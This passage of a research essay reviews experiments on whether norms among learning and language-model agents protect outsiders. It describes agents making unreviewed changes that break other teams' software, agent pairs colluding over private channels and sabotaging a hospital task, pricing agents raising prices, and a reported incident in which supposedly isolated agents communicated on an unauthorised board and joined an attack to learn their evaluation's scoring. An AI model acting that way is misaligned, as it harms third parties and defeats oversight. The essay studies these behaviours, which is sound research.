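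PriENE's results suggest that agents rewarded for following maximin do not always produce the best outcome by that standard. Woodgate and Ajmeri trained agents in a similar berry game, in which each could collect only one colour of berry and some colours were scarcer. Selfish agents received only their own rewards. Others also received a signal showing whether the group's total, its minimum or its equality had improved since the last step. PriENE agents received the average of all three signals.

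| What the agents' reward included | Fewest berries | Total berries | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 2.06 | 69.12 | 0.43 |
| Group total (utilitarian) | 1.96 | 77.14 | 0.48 |
| Group minimum (maximin) | 2.09 | 79.51 | 0.42 |
| Equality (egalitarian) | 3.23 | 65.82 | 0.38 |
| All three (PriENE) | 2.81 | 78.64 | 0.37 |

The maximin agents produced the highest total, but their worst-off member did only slightly better than among selfish agents. The egalitarian agents helped the worst-off member most and had the lowest total. PriENE ranked first on equality and second on the other two measures. These are preliminary averages over 1,000 episodes without significance tests, so small differences may be due to chance.

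The mismatch may arise because each signal reflects only the direction of change from one step to the next, while the table shows berries at the end of an episode. An agent may learn to make many tiny improvements for the worst-off agent without ever getting it many berries.

Designers of these experiments supply the agents' concern for others, but not the behaviour that follows from it. This partly answers the objection that the experiments only return what their designers put in. Hughes and colleagues did not tell any agent to clean, and nobody would have predicted from the reward alone that maximin agents would gather the most berries. Someone who wants a particular outcome for society therefore has to measure it rather than infer it from the principle in the code.

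PriENE's definitions also allow a party to drop out of the calculation, because they cover only living agents. Read literally, they let the group's minimum welfare rise when its worst-off member dies, which would give the survivors a favourable signal. A designer could prevent this by keeping dead agents in the calculation with a welfare of zero.

### Considerate agents among selfish ones

In most of these experiments, every agent in a group had the same concern for others. Cooperation is harder in groups where that concern varies. Fehr and Schmidt showed that, under some conditions, one selfish player can lead all the others to stop contributing to a public good, even if they care a lot about equality. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit, and that cooperation through guilt required nearly all agents to feel it.

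Cha has the same weakness in principle. Mashayekhi and colleagues gave all cars a guilt weight of 0.5, so they didn't test what happens when some cars have no guilt. A car without guilt would never give up its right of way, but other cars would still yield to it after a long wait. A car could also get more concessions by exaggerating how long it had waited. The researchers assume that cars share their experience truthfully and leave false information to future work.

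In Fleur's mixed society, a quarter of the agents were altruistic, a quarter prosocial, a quarter selfish and a quarter competitive. They followed the mask norm 63% of the time, no more often than agents in the wholly selfish society. Tzeng and colleagues suggest that the competitive agents reduced compliance.

Selfish members can also change the content of a norm. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022) simulated agents that decide whether a phone should ring. In a society of pragmatic users, the norm was to ring for every call. In a mixed society, it was to ring only for urgent calls and calls from people the user knew, because selfish users preferred to ignore casual calls from strangers. Strangers making casual calls were worse off under this narrower norm.

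### Adding an outsider

None of the experiments with Cha, Fleur or the berry gatherers included outsiders, meaning parties whom the agents could harm but whose welfare the designers left out of the agents' rewards. The experiments therefore can't show whether considerate agents would spare outsiders.

A hypothetical extension of the berry game suggests that agents might not learn to weigh an outsider's welfare. Suppose a neighbour beyond the fence picks from the same bushes as the four agents. One agent strips a bush and throws the berries to the worst-off of the four, whose well-being rises from 7 to 9, while the neighbour's falls from 6 to 3. If the agent's reward covers only the four, the agent earns 0.4 because the minimum well-being has risen. If the reward also covers the neighbour, the agent loses 0.4 because the minimum has fallen from 6 to 3. The learning algorithm is the same in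 both cases, so agents whose reward covers only the four could learn to help one another in ways that harm the neighbour.

Including the neighbour may not be enough to protect it if the rule averages over many parties. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an agent with a β of 0.5 that compares itself with 40 others loses only 0.125 in utility when one of them falls another 10 units of payoff behind it. A maximin rule would protect that party much more if it was the worst-off, but otherwise not at all.

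The designer also has to measure the outsider's welfare. The berry gatherers can observe exactly how well every agent is doing. Cha requires a detectable conflict between two parties and a way for one to report its loss to the other. A camera and a timer could meet both conditions for the pedestrian at the crossing. Meeting them would be harder for people kept awake by traffic, because no car is ever about to collide with them and they cannot report their lost sleep to the cars.

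## Do norms among language-model agents serve people outside the group?

The agents in the berry game learned from rewards their designers set. Language-model agents learn much of their behaviour from human writing, and people can give them rules in ordinary language. They might therefore follow human norms and share the human tendency to overlook outsiders.

Few experiments so far can show whether norms among language-model agents serve people outside the group. Such an experiment has to show that the agents follow a norm and don't just behave alike, include outsiders, and measure what those outsiders gain or lose. The experiments with the clearest norms include no outsiders, and those that measure outsiders' losses don't show that a norm caused them.

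### Conventions among copies of one model

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied arbitrary conventions in populations of 24 language-model agents. All agents in a population ran on the same model, either one of three versions of Meta's Llama or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, two randomly selected agents picked one of ten letters each. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds but wasn't told it was part of a larger population.

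The agents settled on a single letter with all four models, and within 15 rounds with three of them. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on a letter. An agent usually kept a letter that had worked and switched after a failure. Because its choice depended on what earlier partners had done, the shared letter was more than a custom in Bicchieri's sense. But nothing suggests that the agents thought anyone ought to use it, so it was closer to a convention, such as driving on the right, than to a social norm.

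A population could favour one letter even if its members, tested alone, had no preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. After two rounds, they chose it 56.3% of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. For example, agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Such differences grew as agents met one another, until the whole population used the favoured letter.

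Letters affect nobody outside the game. But this result suggests that if two conventions treated outsiders differently, a group could settle on the worse one even though each agent seemed neutral when tested alone.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it took to overturn an established convention. Once a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always used the other. The share needed depended on the model and the letter, with 2% of the population enough in one case and 67% needed in another. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. So a few agents acting for outsiders might be able to replace a harmful convention, and a few hostile agents might be able to introduce one.

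### Voting on how much to fish

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a social norm in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents fished from a shared lake, saw how some of the others were doing, and could punish one another at a loss to themselves. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a norm in words, and the group voted. All agents then received the winning text, and each judged for itself whether others were complying.

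The fish regrew by *r* × stock × (1 − stock/capacity), where *r* is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full. If the lake could hold 100 fish, the agents could sustainably take at most 5 a round at the scarce setting of *r* = 0.2, and 15 at the plentiful setting of 0.6. Gupta and colleagues withheld this formula so that the agents would have to work out the consequences of their fishing instead of recalling a solution from their training.

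The researchers tested seven models with altruistic, selfish or mixed starting beliefs. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds. When fish were scarce, groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Groups of the smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs.

When fish were plentiful, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o agents typically lasted about 30. Smaller models often did better with selfish starting beliefs, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. An altruistic norm can therefore harm the group's own members if they give up too much to follow it.

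Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system for three of the models.

| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither learn from others nor vote on a norm | 16.2 |
| Learn from others only | 17.6 |
| Both | About 23 |
| Vote on a norm only | 27.1 |

The figure for "both" follows from the paper's other averages. Voting seems to account for most of the difference, which is evidence that the shared norm influenced the agents' behavior. Learning from successful agents may have weakened the norm's effect, since an agent that overfishes looks successful until the fish run out.

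The experiment includes no one outside the group. One of the altruistic starting beliefs is "Preserve the lake for future generations", but no later generation ever fishes there. Survival time measures only how well the current members do, so judging these norms by it is like judging the whalers' rules without considering their effect on whales.

### Willingness to help, and unfair treatment

Zhou, Wang and colleagues used a simulation called ProSim to study how agents help others in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2026). An earlier version of the paper, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), describes 104 agents with traits such as age, income and personality. The researchers ran the agents on five models in turn and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how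 willing they were to donate, volunteer, recycle or help in other ways.

The agents also judged how one player had divided $30 with another. They could accept the division and receive $10, or give up some of that money to wipe out the divider's share. Suppose the divider keeps $25 and gives away $5, and an agent pays $2 to punish him. The other player still has $5, but the total held by all three falls from $40 to $13. Such punishment helps victims only if it deters unfairness later, and in this game the players changed every time.

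GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished very unfair divisions more often than human participants did. DeepSeek-V3 often punished unfair divisions, almost regardless of the cost, while Qwen 2.5 rarely punished. A norm of fairness could explain the punishments, but so could each model's trained response to unequal numbers, because punishing did not require the agents to expect anything of one another.

In another study, some agents received recognition for helping while others got none for the same help. Average willingness to help fell by 25% to 32%, and by 19% to 23% when helping was a greater burden for some agents than for others. Zhou and colleagues gave 20% of a network of GPT-4o agents unequal burdens and let agents see some of their neighbours' choices. By the tenth of 30 rounds, most agents reported unfairness, and willingness to help declined even among those with no unequal burden.

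Zhou and colleagues describe this as the erosion of prosocial norms, but they measured agents' stated willingness to help, not their expectations. An agent might lower its rating because it no longer thinks others expect help, or because it copies the lower ratings it sees. The people who would have received help are imaginary, so the study cannot show what harm the decline did.

### Favours that break other people's software

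*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) does include outsiders. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in shared software. Alice needs a change to a file that only Bob can edit. She has been told to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that are safe for other teams, but the reviewer has stopped responding. Bob can make the change but gains nothing from it, and Alice cannot return the favour because their roles stay fixed throughout a run.

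A favour occurs when Bob, without review, makes a change that Alice's task needs and his own doesn't. Agreeing to make the change doesn't count. The outsiders are other teams whose services use the same files but who take no part in the conversation. Choudhury and colleagues call a favour harmful if it makes those services fail their tests and undoing only that favour makes them pass again.

For example, Alice's service may need to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits every service to 100. Bob could raise the limit for everyone, which breaks another team's service, or add a separate limit for Alice's service. Half of the tasks in the main experiment contained such a trap, and every trap had a safe alternative. The tests that Alice and Bob could run still passed after a harmful change, so they had no direct sign of the damage.

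Each run had two warm-up tasks with the reviewer present, then ten tasks without the reviewer. In one version, the warm-up tasks were safe. In the other, they contained traps, so the agents could see the reviewer reject harmful changes. The table shows the results from 50 runs of each version.

| Model | Tasks with a favour, after safe warm-ups | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks, after safe warm-ups | The same share, after warm-ups with traps |
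|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Bob rarely refused explicitly. When he didn't help, he usually did nothing or approved the idea without acting on it. Claude agents nearly always found a safe way to help, which shows that the traps were avoidable.

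Choudhury and colleagues also adapted tasks from real software projects. At least one favour occurred in 95% of those runs for every model, and Claude agents did favours in 89% of tasks. These tasks had no absent teams, so they provide no evidence about harm.

The real-project tasks suggest that the agents' helping didn't have to develop through their interactions. Gemini agents did favours in 87.5% of tasks when they could see the history of earlier tasks and in 71% when they couldn't, but with the history GPT agents did slightly fewer favours and DeepSeek agents did about the same number. Agents that help a stranger without any shared history probably bring the habit from their training. In Bicchieri's terms, such helping is closer to a custom than to a social norm, although the experiment didn't measure what agents expected of each other.

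### Why it worked better to limit the helpers

Choudhury and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Luna agents extra rules. Under one, agents were to send requests only to the reviewer. Under another, they were to edit only what their own task required. In a separate test, the researchers removed the channel where agents could see one another's messages.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks | Requesters who succeeded |
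|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
| Edit only for your own task | 0% | No favours | 0% |
| No shared channel | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |

The rule about requests failed even though requesters obeyed it perfectly. Alice stopped asking Bob for favours, but he could still see her messages to the reviewer, and he volunteered. Agents did fewer favours, but the ones they did were no safer. The rule about edits applied to the agent making the change, so it stopped favours whether or not anyone had asked for them. In Coleman's terms, a norm meant to protect the absent teams should have helpers as its targets, because only their actions can cause the harm.

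With this protection in place, owners like Bob still finished their own tasks, but no requester did. The rule resembles the workshop owners' norm of treating their waste, which protects outsiders but burdens members. Everyone did better in a comparison where the reviewer remained available throughout. Favours disappeared, and requesters' success rose from 54% to 93%.

The researchers also tried to make favours safer without banning them, either by penalising agents for harm or by telling them about the damage after each task. They used only trap tasks for these tests. The third column is the product of the first two, which is the number of harmful favours per 100 tasks.

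| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Requesters who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 70.5% |
| List of edited files when something broke | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 83.0% |
| The exact change that broke it | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 83.5% |

Telling agents exactly what had gone wrong prevented almost as much harm as the penalty, and more requesters succeeded. Ignorance therefore explains much of the original harm, unlike in Engel and Rockenbach's experiment, where actors knew what bystanders earned and at first showed no restraint. But even with the best feedback, about a fifth of favours were still harmful, and feedback arrives only after somebody has lost something.

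Choudhury and colleagues describe a stricter alternative that they did not test. Agents could help outside their own tasks only if a check first showed that nobody other than the person being helped would be worse off. If the check never wrongly approved a change, and if reviewed changes and edits for an agent's own task were also harmless, no approved change would harm a third party. This software version of the no-harm rule requires a complete list of the people who might be harmed, which members of a group tend not to have.

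### Measuring collusion inside a team

Bob's favours cause harm by accident. *Colosseum* tests whether agents in a cooperative team pursue their own aims at the team's expense. The tasks include allocating software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving patients through hospitals. The main test compares a team in which two agents share a private channel with a team that has only a public one.

The main measure of the agents' actions is coalition advantage, which is the average regret of the agents outside the pair minus the average regret inside it. An agent's regret is the number of points it missed by not choosing its best action, given what everyone else did.

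Suppose every agent has a regret of 3, so the advantage is 0. If private talks reduce the pair's regret to 1, the advantage rises to 2 even though nobody else has lost anything. It also rises to 2 if the pair's regret stays at 3 and everyone else's increases to 5. The measure would miss a loss if the pair took the easiest jobs and the others made the best of what remained, because nobody would have any regret but the others would be worse off. Comparing outsiders' actual scores with and without the channel would show the loss more directly.

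The researchers also measure how far the whole team falls short of its best possible result, and they use another language model to rate the conversations for collusion. Both measures matter because agents sometimes planned to collude but didn't act on the plan.

The private channel increased coalition advantage in 11 of 19 models, although nobody had told the agents to favour themselves. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the channel made no difference and each model's figure was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The conversation rating rose by at least one point on its 0–5 scale for only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, coalition advantage increased in 15 models. Under the same assumption, 15 or more would rise only about 1% of the time.

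A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. In one of their examples, the pair use the channel to avoid choosing the same job, which could help everyone, so it would be wrong to call that a norm against outsiders.

The hospital task comes closest to including outsiders whose welfare matters, because the team's score depends partly on how long simulated patients wait. Pairs that included the agent controlling supplies could pursue their own reward without noticeably worsening the overall result, but they did worsen it when the researchers told them to sabotage the system. The score also includes supplies and transfers, so it doesn't show how much of the loss fell on patients. And agents that follow an instruction to sabotage aren't following a norm of their own.

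### High prices without an agreement

In a market, the outsiders are easier to identify because collusion usually costs customers money. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), researchers studied collusion in simpler pricing programs that learned by trial and error before they studied it in language models. The simpler programs often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. In work first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked whether language models avoid these obstacles and raise prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. They claimed to be the first to study this experimentally.

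*Institutional AI* (2026) reviews two studies. In a 2024 experiment, profit-seeking language-model firms that remembered past rounds divided a market between them, even without communicating directly. Affonso (2026) found harm to consumers in a market where AI agents shop for them. Platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the shopping agents' biases.

Affonso's result shows a loss to outsiders, but it doesn't establish that a norm caused it. Each seller may have found the most profitable response to its rivals' behaviour. To show that a norm supports high prices, researchers would need to change what a seller expects of its rivals and see whether its price changes. They would also need evidence that the sellers treat a price cut as a breach. The retaliation that Sivachandran and Paleja measure would be relevant, though a seller may also match a rival's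 price cut just to keep its customers.

These markets are also simpler than real ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and information. Two copies of one model may settle on the same high price more easily than two different models would.

### Do the experiments create the behaviour they find?

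In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the language models in the letter-matching study may have been trained on text about the experiment. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination from training data is an important problem, which their original paper had mentioned, but deny that it explains their main results.

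Their denial is more convincing for some results than others. A model might have learned from its training text that players of such games usually end up agreeing. It is harder to see how this would make a population favour M over Q when its members show no preference at the start.

Prompts can also suggest the behaviour that researchers hope to find. Zhou and colleagues included each agent's levels of empathy and altruism in its prompt, so it isn't surprising that altruism helped predict GPT-4o's willingness to help. Gupta and colleagues list prompt sensitivity as a limitation, even though they withheld the payoff formula.

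Choudhury and colleagues didn't tell agents to help in the main experiment, which makes the favours harder to dismiss, but their design left requesters almost no other way to succeed. When owners had only four turns per task instead of 15, favours fell to zero, but telling the owners to help where possible raised the rate to 87%. The results therefore depend on the model's instructions and time limit as well as the model itself. They are still useful because agents at work also have instructions and deadlines, but a company can't assume that its own agents will behave the same way.

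Another objection is that simulated victims only stand in for real ones. This matters most for Zhou and colleagues, who propose replacing people with their agents in studies of society. Their own comparison gives reason for caution, since financial incentives strongly increased people's willingness to help but had mixed effects on the models. Ashery and colleagues avoid the problem by studying agents' behavior in its own right.

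In the favour experiment, the harm falls on sets of software tests. Undoing the favour repairs the failure, which shows that the favour caused it. But the experiment doesn't measure how much the failure matters, because a failed test counts the same whether it delays an internal report or stops people's wages from being paid.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no genuine society of AI agents exists yet. Such a society, they say, would need agents with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and enough sustained, large-scale interaction to produce patterns that the individual agents don't explain. They say the letter-matching populations lack separate objectives and sufficient scale. The main letter-matching experiment had ten competing conventions, though they describe the study as having only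 two, which is true of only some of its tests.

Programs already respond to one another in real markets. *Institutional AI* cites a 2016 study that found automated pricing widespread on platforms such as Amazon Marketplace. That study predates language-model agents, and automated pricing alone is not evidence of collusion, let alone of a norm.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed a real outsider. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them.

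The agents clearly coordinated, but this was during an evaluation, and a shared interest in the scoring could explain why so many joined. A norm would require more, such as agents joining because they thought the others expected it, or criticising those that held back. Researchers could check the agents' messages for signs of this.
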